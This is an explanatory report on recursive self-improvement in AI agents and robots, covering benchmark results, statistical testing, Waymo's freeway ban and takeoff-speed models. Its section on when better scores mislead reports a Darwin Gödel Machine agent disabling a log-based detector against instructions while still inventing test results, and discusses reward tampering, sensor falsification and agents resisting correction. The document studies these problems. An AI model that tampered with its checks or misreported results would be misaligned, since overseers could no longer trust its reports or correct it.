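The Gödel machine passes a version of this test by design. Before each rewrite, it has to prove that switching to the new code will work better over its remaining lifetime than keeping the old code. This result is only theoretical, because the design remains impractical.

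Zhang and colleagues ran a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine with a frozen editor, meaning that the starting agent wrote every edit. After 80 rounds each on SWE-bench, this version scored 39.0% and the full system scored 50.0%. However, the frozen-editor version cost about $10,000, less than half as much as the full system. The difference in scores could also be luck. In He's simulations, 90% of runs ended between 37% and 65% with the full system's settings, and between 31% and 59% with the frozen editor's. On Polyglot, the full system scored 38.0% and the frozen-editor version scored 28.0%. This result seems more reliable, because three runs of the full system gave similar scores.

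He's analysis suggests that self-editing had an advantage because it produced more candidates that worked. Better agents did not make better edits on average. On SWE-bench, 49% of attempts gave a working agent when agents edited themselves, compared with 33% for the frozen editor. The frozen editor's rate also fell during the run, from 42% in the first half to 23% in the second, as the agents it had to edit became less like itself. More working candidates mean more testing, which may explain part of the difference in cost. So the evidence for recursion is weak and limited to avoiding broken edits.

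The Huxley-Gödel Machine's results do not help answer the question. Wang and colleagues gave all three systems the same starting point and the same number of tests, but none of the three was a frozen copy. The researchers, not the system, also invented the better way of choosing parents.

The best evidence comes from *Hyperagents*, in which Zhang and colleagues took meta agents that had already improved themselves on paper review and robot rewards and gave them a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. They froze each meta agent and let it edit the original task agent for 50 rounds. The median gain in accuracy was 0.620 (95% confidence interval 0.550 to 0.660). The original meta agent, frozen in the same way, had a median gain of 0.0 (0.0 to 0.130).

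This is a clear pass when both sides get the same number of rounds, though those rounds may have used different amounts of compute. But the comparison was with a weak baseline. The task agent again started at zero because its answers were in the wrong format, and the original meta agent usually failed to fix this. In a longer experiment, Zhang and colleagues let the meta agents keep editing themselves. After 200 rounds, the system that started with the improved version scored 0.640 and the one that started from scratch scored 0.610, a difference that could easily be chance. They accept that their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement, which would require a long series of improvers, each beating the one before it.

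### What editing the harness cannot change

Editing the harness changes the model's input, its tools, the number of attempts and the choice of which answer to submit, but not the model's own ability at each step. How much that ability matters depends on how good the harness already is. Zhang and colleagues tested the Darwin Gödel Machine's first and best harnesses with a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on 200 SWE-bench tasks. The newer model scored 19.0% with the crude first harness, no better than the old model, and 59.5% with the best one.

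The Huxley-Gödel Machine's longest run began with a stronger agent, and there switching to a larger model helped more than improving the harness. On SWE-bench Lite, a related set of tasks, the improved harness raised GPT-5 mini's score from 44.0% to 49.0%. Replacing GPT-5 mini with the larger GPT-5 in the same harness raised the score to 57.3%.

Retraining would change the model itself. In STaR, one of the methods that Liu and colleagues survey, a model writes out its reasoning on many problems, a filter keeps the attempts that reach the right answer, and the model trains on those before trying again. What it learns is then stored in its weights and no longer depends on instructions or notes. If the same model also writes the program's edits, retraining could make it better at improving the program too. Zhang and colleagues left retraining out of the Darwin Gödel Machine because training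 large models takes so much computing power.

To be recursive, the loop would have to improve the training program as well as retrain the model. Nightly retraining doesn't make the flood model recursive, and the programs that became superhuman at Go and chess in 2017 by playing against themselves never changed their learning algorithm. Improving the training program is closer to the work that AI companies are now handing over to their own models. A frozen-copy test of a new training program would require training at least two models, one with the old program and one with the new. For a large model, that would cost far more than any of the experiments described here.

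## Rewriting code from sensor readings

The coding agents in the previous section could test a change entirely on a computer. An agent that learns from physical measurements has to move or act to find out whether a change worked, and conditions may be different the next time. In *WiSI*, Liu and Du (2026) studied how these constraints affect the way a program is rewritten. They used simulated houses and left physical robots to future work.

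### An agent with a bad connection

The agent moves through a house and has 60 seconds to answer each question about the objects it finds, such as how many there are or what state they are in. It can use its own vision software or send camera images over a wireless link to a more accurate model on a nearby computer. Distance and walls weaken the signal, and under heavy congestion the agent gets only 1% of the transmission time.

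The starting program sends whole camera frames. A language model reads the current program, a summary of the results (including how many uploads timed out) and a sample of detailed logs, then proposes two rewritten versions. The system runs both versions and the current program on the same 40 new tasks and keeps whichever does best. After four such generations, Liu and Du tested the final program on 400 reference tasks. They ran eight separate lineages this way under each network condition.

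| Network during improvement | Success on a perfect link | Light congestion | Moderate congestion | Heavy congestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect link | 82.2% | 78.2% | 69.6% | 40.0% |
| Light congestion | 84.0% | 82.8% | 81.8% | 75.1% |
| Moderate congestion | 83.6% | 82.4% | 81.6% | 75.2% |
| Heavy congestion | 79.0% | 78.5% | 78.2% | 77.2% |
| Half perfect, half heavy | 83.0% | 80.1% | 79.8% | 77.5% |

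On heavily congested networks, programs improved under the same congestion succeeded in 77.2% of tasks, compared with 40.0% for programs improved on a perfect link. The perfect-link programs typically attempted 13 to 16 uploads per task, and 12 to 15 of them timed out. The programs improved under congestion sent small images, often cropped to the relevant object. They made 5 to 9 uploads per task and averaged fewer than 0.6 timeouts. In a separate test with a real vision model, cropping reduced accuracy only slightly, from 91.9% with full frames of about 133 kilobytes to 90.1% with cropped images of about 7 kilobytes.

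The programs learned almost as much from light congestion as from heavy congestion, probably because light congestion still caused enough slow uploads to make smaller images look worthwhile. A practice environment may not need to be as harsh as the real one, as long as the important problem sometimes occurs in it.

The network affects the loop through the logs that the language model reads before it proposes an edit (feedback) and through the scores that determine which candidate survives (selection). Liu and Du separated these effects by collecting the logs on one network and running the selection tests on another. When selection always ran under heavy congestion, switching the logs from the perfect link to the congested one raised final success by 23.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 16.8 to 28.7).

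The language model's first responses help explain this. Of the responses that contained code, 3 of 13 used compact images when the model read logs from the perfect link, compared with all 12 when it read logs from the congested link. Selection then affected how many compact candidates lasted. When the model always read logs from the congested link, tests on that link kept 23 of 62, while tests on the perfect link kept 9 of 60.

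This is much stronger evidence that feedback can steer edits than He found in the Darwin Gödel Machine's logs. The likely reason is that many of the failures had a single cause, oversized images. Feedback also helped in He's smaller studies when many failures shared one cause. The gains were not just lucky scores, since 94% of the candidates that replaced their parents also did better than them on the reference tasks.

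More testing would not have made up for testing on the wrong network. In another experiment, Liu and Du chose among 16 handwritten programs using up to 64 runs of each. Under heavy congestion, the program chosen on a perfect link scored 29.0 points below the best of the 16, compared with 3.8 points below when the selection tests were congested too.

Liu and Du also compared rewriting with tuning, in which an algorithm adjusts eight settings of a fixed program, such as image size and time limits. Under heavy congestion, tuning reached 53.1% with the same testing budget and 61.2% with about eleven times that budget, compared with 77.2% for rewriting. The rewritten programs still beat the perfect-link programs by 40.9 points in 20 unseen houses and by 24.4 points on recorded mobile-network speeds. The experiment shows a program improving from physical feedback, but it doesn't show an improver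 getting better, because the language model that wrote the edits never changed.

### Failures that have to happen first

A perfect link never produces an upload timeout, so nothing in its logs can prompt a fix for one. Liu and Du give a formula for the general case. If a failure has probability f in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in N runs is

P = 1 − (1 − f)^N

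The term (1 − f)^N is the chance that every run avoids the failure.

| How often the failure happens | Seen in 40 runs | Seen in 3,000 runs | Seen in 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 run in 100 | 33% | almost certain | almost certain |
| 1 run in 1,000 | 4% | 95% | almost certain |
| 1 run in 1,000,000 | 0.004% | 0.3% | 10% |

The clearest gain from sensing at scale is finding rare failures. A billion runs of a program in varied conditions will turn up failures that a hundred runs almost never would. Scale may help less with measurement, since a billion thermometers with slightly correlated errors may measure a temperature no better than a hundred independent ones.

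The runs have to be varied, because a hundred thousand trips down the same street on sunny days reveal little about snow. If f is zero, as it is for timeouts on a perfect link, P stays at zero however many runs there are.

The editor also has to find the logs that show the failure. A one-in-a-thousand failure would occur about 100 times in 100,000 runs, but an editor that read 20 logs at random would have only a 2% chance of seeing one. It needs a way to pick out the relevant logs, such as a count of timeouts. If no sensor or check detects a failure, the run will look like a success.

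### What robots revise from experience

*Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (Dong, Xia et al., 2026) reviews work on robots and simulated agents that keep changes based on their own experience. It sorts these into changes to the virtual environment where the agent practises, the main model's weights, the harness, and the robot's body.

Changes to the harness are the most common. For example, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra controlled a robot directly, starting from a single demonstration and writing down lessons after each practice run. Its success rate on a set of tasks rose from 46.7% to 81.7% without any change to its weights. Notes like these do not always help another model. In a different system, a strong agent wrote a guide for a weaker one, which at first did worse with the guide than without it. The weaker agent did clearly better after the strong agent revised the guide using the weaker agent's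 runs.

Robot bodies are harder to improve this way. Most of the systems that Dong and colleagues reviewed search for a design for one fixed task and never reuse that design. One system designs flexible, trunk-like robots. Of its designs, 96.2% passed its feasibility checks, but only 26.7% could do their task after training.

PEAR changes a language model's weights to train it to control a robot. The model, an open one with 27 billion weights, receives camera images and the robot's state, then chooses where the robot's hand should go next. It practises in simulation, without human demonstrations, and is rewarded only for completing the task. Training raised its success rate from 1.6% to 74.4% on LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. On new tasks in familiar scenes, it reached 57.4%, compared with 0.75% for π0.5, a robot model trained on demonstrations.

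The trained model also succeeded in 60% of trials on a physical two-armed robot that it had never practised with, while the original model succeeded in none. Nine tests of reasoning, coding and vision showed no measurable loss of its other abilities. Training took about 50,000 hours of computing on H100 chips, or the equivalent. PEAR is good evidence that practice in simulation can produce skills that carry over to real hardware. It did not revise its own training method, though, so it is ordinary rather than recursive self-improvement.

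Some robot systems change how they improve. Dong and colleagues list 29 that revise their memory, tools or control code, and classify 7 of these as recursive because their changes affect the process that proposes or accepts later ones. One of the seven, MEMENTO, revises the program that scores its candidates. Another, EmbodiedRSI, chooses the physical experiments that will best distinguish between competing explanations.

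None of the studies in the survey ran the frozen-copy test on a changed improvement process, so robotics lacks even the limited evidence that *Hyperagents* provides. Of the 29 systems, eight keep individual changes without testing them, and four more check only that the new code runs. *Scale and Selection* comes closest to a fair comparison, because it held the editor fixed and varied the rule for accepting edits. Success on unseen tasks rose when a new version was kept only if it beat the current one, but not when every edit was accepted.

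### A fleet whose software people approve

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities, and its fleet is large enough to reveal rare failures. Waymo says its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026. It had earlier reported a pace of more than 4 million miles a week. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) counted 20 million miles of public-road driving since 2009, most of it with a trained operator in the driver's seat. At 4 million miles a week, the fleet covers that distance in five weeks.

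Waymo's cars were involved in 0.67 injury-causing crashes per million miles, compared with an estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. The human figure excludes freeways, where Waymo had problems in November.

Waymo had known about the problem for months. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) recounts that the company paused freeway rides in May because its cars were driving into closed construction zones. Its recall report in June described more than a dozen such cases, and Waymo resumed the rides later in the year. On 5 November three of its cars entered another closure, near Burlingame. Waymo said that incident involved no injuries or collisions. The next day a Waymo car tried to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the company from running driverless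 cars on freeways on 11 November, citing "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway rides nationwide, including in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, three of the five freeway markets listed in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars after California ban* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

The large fleet had made the failure visible, but it recurred after the first fixes. Driving more miles helps most with finding failures, and less with fixing them or proving that the fixes work.

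Waymo's cars collect the readings, but the company and its regulators decide what happens next. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes a readiness review and approval before deployment. Staff then monitor whether the cars meet the standards behind that approval. California controls where the cars may operate. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes stricter readiness criteria for permits, broader data reporting and new enforcement tools. Before it reopens the freeways, the DMV wants proof that the system reliably detects construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. According to Potter, it has given no date for a decision.

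The visibility formula also gives a rough estimate of how much proof that might take. To be 95% confident that a failure happens less than once in a million miles, a company needs about three million miles without one. The ban makes this evidence harder to collect, because Waymo can now test on California's freeways only with trained specialists behind the wheel.

### How long one round takes

Cycle time, the time from proposing a change to knowing whether it helped, has four parts:

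cycle time = proposing + deploying + waiting for outcomes + judging

A language model can propose an edit in minutes, and a software update can reach a fleet quickly once someone approves it. Waiting for outcomes often takes far longer, partly because small improvements are hard to tell apart from luck. If the old version succeeds with probability p₁ and the new one with probability p₂, the number of independent trials needed for each version is about

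n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The figure 7.85 comes from two common choices: a 5% risk of seeing a difference when there is none, and an 80% chance of detecting a real one.

| Success rate, old and new | Trials per version |
|---|---|
| 40% and 77% | about 24 |
| 50% and 60% | about 385 |
| 50% and 51% | about 40,000 |

Halving the size of the improvement roughly quadruples the number of trials needed to detect it. The first row is close to the gap Liu and Du found, which explains how batches of 40 tasks could be enough. A system that has already made its big improvements will need much larger tests to find the small ones that remain. Giving both versions the same tasks can reduce the number of trials, because a hard task then counts against both.

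Distinguishing a 50% success rate from a 51% one takes about 80,000 trials in total. Dong and colleagues cite an evaluation in which GPT-6 Astra took an average of 397 seconds to finish a task on a real robot. One robot working eight hours a day would need about three years to finish 80,000 of these tasks, not counting the time to reset the objects after each one. At $4.87 a task, the model alone would cost about $390,000. ZAP, a much smaller model, matched Astra's 96.7% success rate but took 146 seconds and cost $0.29 per task, so the same test would take a little over a year and cost about $23,000.

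A fleet can do this far faster. If each mile counts as one trial, cars covering 4 million miles a week complete 80,000 trials in under three and a half hours. A real test would need more trials, because the miles are not independent when many cars drive through the same storm.

It also assumes that every mile gives a useful result, but injury-causing crashes are so rare that the fleet's advantage largely disappears. By a similar calculation, detecting a 50% reduction from Waymo's rate of 0.67 per million miles would take about 70 million miles per version, and the fleet would need about eight months to test both versions. Detecting a 10% reduction would take about 2.2 billion miles per version, or more than 20 years for both. Engineers can get faster answers by measuring something more common, such as hard braking, but then they have to know how well it predicts injuries.

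More machines cannot shorten the time that a single trial takes. If each trial lasts d and M machines work in parallel, the wait is about

d × (number of trials / M, rounded up)

As M grows, this falls to d but no lower. Suppose a system adjusts irrigation and the crop takes five months from sowing to harvest. With 80,000 fields it could run the whole comparison in one season, but even with 80 million it would still have to wait five months. If it can plant only once a year, ten improvements that each build on the last take ten years. A later section works out how this affects the speed at which gains can compound.

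### When the world does not wait

Delays also matter while a robot is acting. Dong and colleagues estimate the time for one decision as

T ≈ N × (model time + tool time + network time)

where N is the number of times the agent calls the model. A general-purpose model takes seconds per decision, but an object can slip out of a robot's grip in milliseconds. In one set of trials on a humanoid robot, a single attempt took more than an hour, about 90% of it spent waiting for GPT-6 Astra.

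Many simulators pause while the model thinks, which hides this problem. RT-Safe, one of the tests in the survey, compares results with and without the pause. Models completed about as many tasks with the pause (91.3%) as without it (94.1%), but removing it increased collisions more than twelvefold and cut the share of tasks completed without any safety event from 19.8% to 0.7%. In another test, GPT-6 Astra solved 23 of 54 tasks involving movement with the pause and 17 without it.

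One way to avoid the delay is to have the slow model write or revise a program beforehand. The program can then react quickly without calling the model. Taking an extra minute to propose an edit rarely matters, but a robot that takes an extra second to decide how to catch a falling cup will usually be too late. If something happens that the program doesn't handle, the robot has to wait for the model or fall back on a safe default.

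### What simulation can replace

A simulator can run many trials in parallel and reset each one instantly. PEAR's results on a real robot show that some skills learned in simulation carry over. A simulator also does not have to be accurate in every respect. Liu and Du replaced their detailed map of each house's wireless signal with a simpler model that preserved the overall spread of signal strengths but ignored location. The resulting programs did almost as well under heavy congestion (76.1% compared with 77.2%), even though resending an image from the same spot worked more often in the simpler model than in the detailed one.

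Forecasting code can often be tested on old sensor readings instead of in a simulator. A flood forecaster that changes its snowmelt code can run the old and new versions on readings from past springs, because its forecasts did not affect how much snow melted. Old readings are not enough when a system's actions change what its sensors record. If a new program would have sent Liu and Du's agent to a different room, the old logs do not contain the signal it would have found there. Testing that program requires either a new trial or a simulator that correctly predicts what would have happened.

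Real trials are still needed to find out what the simulator leaves out. Dong and colleagues describe clinic rooms that researchers rebuilt in simulation from photographs. Moving one device slightly could determine whether a robot arm reached the device's screen, so a simulated room could look right and still produce the wrong result. In another study, physical robots moved only 64% to 72% of the distance their models commanded.

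Some systems now use real failures to improve their simulators. After each physical trial in SimEX, a coding agent corrects the simulator until it reproduces what happened, then uses it to screen repairs before the next trial. F4R rebuilds each real failure as a simulated scene and keeps the scene only if the robot's current control program fails there too. The robot can then practise handling a rare failure thousands of times after it has happened once. Dong and colleagues found no system that decides whether to keep a revised simulator by checking if the robot later does better in the real world.

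## When a better score does not mean a better system

An improvement loop keeps a change when the score goes up. Improving the system usually raises the score, but good luck, a way of earning points without doing the task, a faulty instrument, or interference with the measurements can raise it too. A loop that guards against one of these problems can still be vulnerable to the others.

### The luckiest candidate

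Suppose a flood-forecasting system writes 100 new versions of itself, all equally good, and tests each one. The scores have a standard error of 2 points, so chance typically moves a score about 2 points from its true value. (A pass-or-fail test needs about 625 tasks to be that precise when the success rate is near 50%.) The loop picks the version with the highest score, which is only the luckiest, since all the versions are equally good. If the errors follow a bell curve, the largest of 100 is about 2.5 standard errors on average, so the winning score is about 5 points too high.

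| Equally good candidates | Average overstatement of the winner |
|---|---|
| 4 | 2.1 points |
| 16 | 3.5 points |
| 100 | 5.0 points |
| 1,000 | 6.5 points |

When the candidates really differ, part of the winner's lead is genuine. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for the rest, which for independent errors and a fresh test set is

overstatement = κ × √(s² + e²) × e² / (s² + e²)

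Here e is the standard error, s is the spread in the candidates' true quality, and κ is a multiplier that depends on the number of candidates (2.5 for 100). If s and e are both 2 points, the winner scores about 7 points above the average candidate, but only half of that lead reflects higher true quality.

Hu and Tang also had small open models rewrite their own instructions for up to 20 rounds, and checked the results on 600 questions that the loop never used. When the loop scored itself on 16 questions, its final score was 13 to 20 points higher than its accuracy on the unused questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. In one task, sorting bank customers' queries, the 16-question loops raised their own scores by 12.5 points, but their accuracy on the unused questions fell by 0.6 points.

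Luck matters most when little real improvement is left. When GEPA, a program that rewrites a model's instructions, started from its own best earlier result, it reported gains of 25 points on each of two tasks, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points. Luck probably also inflated the Darwin Gödel Machine's score. Its best agent on Polyglot solved 38.0% of the 50 tasks used in the search but only 30.7% of the full benchmark. The starting agent, which nobody had selected for its score, solved about 14% of both.

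The simplest remedy is to test the winner again on fresh tasks. Hu and Tang retested the first and latest versions on 64 unused questions, at a tenth of the loop's testing budget. This removed the average bias and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 to 5.7 points. That error is still as large as many real gains, and measuring a gain of a few points would take a few hundred questions. Once the loop uses a test set to choose the next version, that set no longer counts as fresh.

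*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to reuse one test set safely. The part of the system that writes edits can study detailed results on separate development data, but from the test set it learns only which candidate, if any, was promoted, so later candidates can depend on the test set only through the list of past decisions. The method counts every possible list and divides a fixed error allowance among them. In round 11, with eight candidates per round and two earlier promotions, there are 2,880 possible lists. If the allowance for the whole run is 5%, a candidate has to win by a margin that a useless change would reach less than once in 700 million tries.

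In one experiment, a model spent 200 rounds improving a program that predicts forest types. When the loop always accepted the change with the best positive score, 75 of the accepted changes over 30 runs were useless or harmful, nearly a fifth of the total. The stricter method accepted no such changes. But the final programs were equally good, with gains of 7.04 and 7.02 points, so the stricter method's main benefit was knowing which changes to trust.

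The guarantee assumes that the tasks keep coming from the same source. That assumption can fail because rivers change, and *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) adds that a deployed edit can itself change the conditions under which the system is judged.

### Scoring well without doing the task

More test data corrects for luck but not for gaming. If people score a flood forecaster only on the rivers it chooses to forecast, it can raise its average by leaving out snow-fed rivers, where it does worse, and its score will also rise on every new test set.

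Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes invented results for tests it had never run, and Zhang and colleagues tried to fix this in an experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine. They scored new agents with a detector that relied on the agents' logs. One agent got the perfect score of 2.0 after only two edits, but it had changed the logging, against its instructions, so that the detector no longer worked, and it still invented results. Another agent reduced the problem without gaming the detector but scored only 1.67, so selecting by score alone would have favored the first agent.

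Zhang and colleagues had hidden the detector's code from the agents. They found that gaming was more common when the agents could see the code, but hiding it did not prevent this case. Their archive records every edit, so people can find the one that introduced a suspicious change.

The organisers of RoboDojo, a benchmark for two-armed robots with a public ranking, had a similar problem. Dong and colleagues report that the organisers read the code of the top agent entries and found that the instructions to the model included solution guides for particular tasks, the tolerances of the program that checks success, fixed target coordinates and scoring tables. They now mark such entries as not following their rules for agents. These entries may still control a robot well, but their scores are poor evidence of how they would handle an unfamiliar task.

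*RoboDojo* (2026), which introduced the benchmark, describes hidden layouts as an extra check on results from the public ones. Hidden layouts should expose an entry that relies on fixed coordinates, because the objects will be in different places, but they would not expose one that relies on the checker's tolerances, which stay the same. Reading the code therefore matters, and RoboDojo requires it for verified entries.

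Agents can raise a score without gaming it. In *Evolving Agent Teams* (2026), agents rewrote a RoboDojo controller over 50 rounds. The operators removed other entries' code from the agents' computers and never showed the agents the scores on held-out starting conditions. The final controller scored 62.6 in development and 62.1 on the held-out conditions, so almost all of the measured ability carried over. Both tests used the same 42 tasks, though, so they don't show how well the controller would do on a new task.

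### Faulty and falsified readings

A system that does its task as intended can still learn the wrong thing from a bad instrument. *Recent Cooling of the Upper Ocean* (Lyman, Willis and Johnson, 2006) reported that the upper ocean had lost about 3.2 × 10²² joules of heat between 2003 and 2005, about a fifth of what it had gained over the previous half-century. Water contracts as it cools, so the result was hard to reconcile with satellite measurements showing that sea level was still rising.

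Willis, Lyman and colleagues traced most of the cooling to two instrument errors in *In Situ Data Biases and Recent Ocean Heat Content Variability* (2009). A small fraction of the floats in Argo, a new ocean network, read much too cold. Older disposable probes read slightly too warm, so the ocean seemed to cool as floats replaced them. After removing the faulty data, the researchers found no significant warming or cooling between 2003 and 2006.

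A self-rewriting ocean model trained on the original data would have scored well for predicting a cooling that never happened. Running the old and new versions side by side would not have revealed the error, because both would have been scored against the same faulty readings.

Cross-checking compares instruments that should agree but are likely to fail in different ways. Suppose a river gauge has a standard error of 5 centimetres and a satellite measuring the same river has one of 12. If the errors are independent, the difference between the two readings has a standard error of

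√(5² + 12²) = 13 centimetres

For a single daily difference, an alarm set at three standard errors would go off at 39 centimetres, so it would usually miss a gauge that had drifted by 20. But the average of 100 independent daily differences has a standard error of 1.3 centimetres, so the same rule would catch a drift of about 4. A disagreement between two instruments doesn't show which one is wrong, but a third instrument can usually identify it if only one has failed.

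Outsiders can also falsify readings. Most large ships broadcast their identity and position by radio. In June 2021 these broadcasts showed a British and a Dutch warship sailing from Odesa towards the Russian naval base at Sevastopol, while live webcams showed both ships still in port. Bjorn Bergman of SkyTruth, an environmental group, found false tracks for about a hundred warships that year and used satellite images to check where ships really were.

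Deliberate falsification is harder to catch than a fault because an attacker can make several false readings agree. *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2009) proved that an attacker who knew enough about a grid and controlled enough meters could get false readings past the standard consistency check. Cross-checks are therefore stronger when separate organisations own and protect the instruments. Digital signatures can prove which device sent a reading, but a tampered gauge can still send a false reading with a valid signature.

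### When the system can change its own readings

Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau described an extreme version of this problem in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). They imagined an ideally intelligent agent with a "delusion box", a device between the world and the agent's sensors that the agent can program to change what it observes. They argued that an agent built to maximise its reward signal would use the box to give itself the highest possible reward. An agent that seeks certain observations would also use it, and so would an agent that tries to predict its observations, because the box can make them perfectly predictable. The exception was an agent that seeks knowledge, because invented observations would teach it nothing about the world.

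A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a flood-control system earns a point for each day that the gauges stay below the danger level. By running the pumps well, it earns 95 points in 100 days. By altering the gauges it would earn 100, unless someone noticed and took all its points away. If the chance of that is q, the expected total from altering them is

100 × (1 − q)

This is more than 95 whenever q is below 5%. A system that ranks plans by expected points would then choose this plan, even without malice.

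The argument applies to agents that plan effectively to maximise reward. A trained network may not work that way, and a forecaster with no access to the gauges cannot alter them. But a forecaster that rewrites itself can edit the code that processes the gauges' readings. The Darwin Gödel Machine's altered logs are a small real example of interference with a measurement. They came from a process of trying edits and scoring the results, and do not show that the agent planned to deceive anyone.

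*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter, Kumar and Krakovna, 2021) analyses how an agent might tamper with the program that computes its reward, the human feedback that trains this program, or the readings that go into it. The paper uses causal diagrams to find where an agent could gain by tampering, then looks for designs that remove the gain.

One way to discourage an agent from replacing its reward program with a more generous one is to make it judge every future plan by its current program. The replacement then brings no benefit by that measure. But some agents of this type would also have a reason to stop people from correcting a mistake in the program.

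One way to keep an agent from profiting by tampering with sensor readings is to base its reward on its best estimate of the world. An agent that had altered a flood gauge would still estimate that the street was under water, so it would gain nothing. This works only if the estimate is accurate and the designers can find it inside the agent's model.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, examines this difficulty using the example of an AI system that operates a vault guarding a diamond. People judge the system's plans by looking at the predicted camera images. A plan might let a thief take the diamond and leave the camera showing a picture of it. The model that predicts the images might contain the information that the diamond is gone, so the researchers would like to train it to answer questions about the diamond truthfully.

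People can give correct training answers only for cases they understand. In those cases, a model that reports the truth gives the same answers as one that reports what a person would believe from the images. Their answers differ only when the images mislead people, which is when the truth matters most. Adding more cameras makes deception harder, but a capable enough system might find a plan that fools them all. The center offered prizes for solutions in 2022 and awarded $274,000 for partial ideas, but none solved the problem in general. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger et al., 2023) later tested detection methods on language models. The methods beat simple baselines on most datasets but still missed some cases.

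The most practical defence is to stop the system from editing the instruments, logs and test answers, and to send people to inspect some of the rivers. Even then, a system with no access to a gauge's software might lower the reading by draining only the water around the gauge. Protecting the tests also limits how recursive the system can be. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues note that a fully self-referential system should in principle be able to change how it is evaluated.

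### How later versions inherit an error

Each version of a self-rewriting system starts from an earlier one, so a mistake that passes the tests stays in the code until something catches it. Suppose each accepted change adds an average of p hidden defects, and each round of checks removes a share c of those present. If D is the current number of defects, the next number is

(1 − c) × D + p

The number of defects levels off at p/c, where p is the chance that a change adds a defect and c is the fraction of defects removed each round. If one change in five adds a defect and each round removes 10% of them, the system ends up with about two. If the checks can't detect these defects and so remove none, the system will have about 20 after 100 changes, and the number will keep growing.

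Errors in the feedback do not always do lasting harm. One robot system that Dong and colleagues reviewed kept improving even though only 63% of the attempts its judge marked as successes had actually succeeded. Scattered mistakes like these can partly cancel out. A consistent error is more serious because it favours the same wrong edits every time. If a gauge reads too low, the loop will reject an edit that corrects the forecasts, because the correction makes the score worse. An error in the scoring program can likewise cause the loop to reject the edit that would fix it.

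Some errors would slow a takeoff. *PACE* (2026) describes agents that accepted 13 to 21 changes to themselves per run, and 72% to 100% of these brought no real improvement. The weakest agent's true accuracy fell by about 5 points. A loop like this wastes computing time and may damage the skills it needs for further improvement. Model collapse can have the same effect. Stricter tests reduce the damage but make each cycle longer. In *PACE*, fewer than one change per run passed the statistical tests, and accuracy stayed at its starting level.

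An error is more dangerous when it leaves the system's abilities intact. Sun and colleagues' simplest loop made dozens of bad promotions and still finished level with the strictest, so rapid progress does not prove that every accepted change was sound. Developers can test coding ability by running the code, but their tests of whether a system will behave safely in a new situation are weaker. A system could therefore become more capable while learning to game its safety tests. Zhang and colleagues warn that if benchmarks omit properties such as safety, self-improvement could amplify the resulting faults over successive generations. In the worst case, this could contribute to a loss of control.

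Speed makes this harder to correct. If a fault in the snowmelt code shows up only during the spring floods, a system that adopts one change a day could build more than 300 versions on top of it before anyone noticed. Engineers could go back to a version from before the fault, but they would need a test to tell which versions have it, and they would lose the good changes made since then.

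## How gains compound and how fast takeoff could be

Even a loop that avoided all these errors might take off slowly, or not at all. Whether it takes off, and how quickly, depends on how much each improvement helps produce the next and how long each one takes. Whether a takeoff counts as "fast" also depends on the measure, and writers use different ones.

### Three measures of speed

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, defines takeoff speed by duration. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, defines it by world economic growth in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. The world economy now grows by roughly 3% a year and takes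 more than 20 years to double, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would be faster than any growth the world has seen. Yudkowsky's "explosion" is a sudden local jump, in which one system pulls ahead of the rest.

Whether a takeoff counts as fast depends on the definition. Suppose world output doubles in four years as businesses adopt AI, then doubles again in the fifth year. Late in that fifth year, AI systems at several rival companies go from roughly human ability to far beyond it within three days. This takeoff is fast by Bostrom's definition and slow by Christiano's. It isn't the local jump Yudkowsky described, because no single system gets ahead.

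### The basic model

A simple model of compounding comes from Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson. Let A be software efficiency, meaning how much useful work AI does with a fixed amount of computing power, and let K be the total research effort to date. Both start at 1, and

A = K^r

The exponent r, the returns to research, is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of K. If AI does all the research on a fixed set of computers, software that is twice as efficient does twice as much research a month, so K grows at a rate proportional to A.

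To double A, the researchers have to multiply K by 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before, but software that is twice as efficient does the work. The time it takes changes by a factor of

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

With a first doubling of 12 months, the lengths in months are:

| Doubling | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 | 12 |
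| Second | 16.2 | 12 | 9.5 |
| Third | 21.7 | 12 | 7.6 |
| Fourth | 29.3 | 12 | 6.0 |
| Fifth | 39.4 | 12 | 4.8 |
| Sixth | 53.0 | 12 | 3.8 |
| Seventh | 71.3 | 12 | 3.0 |

Research gets harder in all three columns. At r = 0.7, the difficulty grows faster than the AI workforce, so progress slows. At r = 1, the two effects cancel out, and efficiency grows at a steady exponential rate. At r = 1.5, the workforce grows faster than the difficulty, and each doubling of efficiency takes about a fifth less time than the last.

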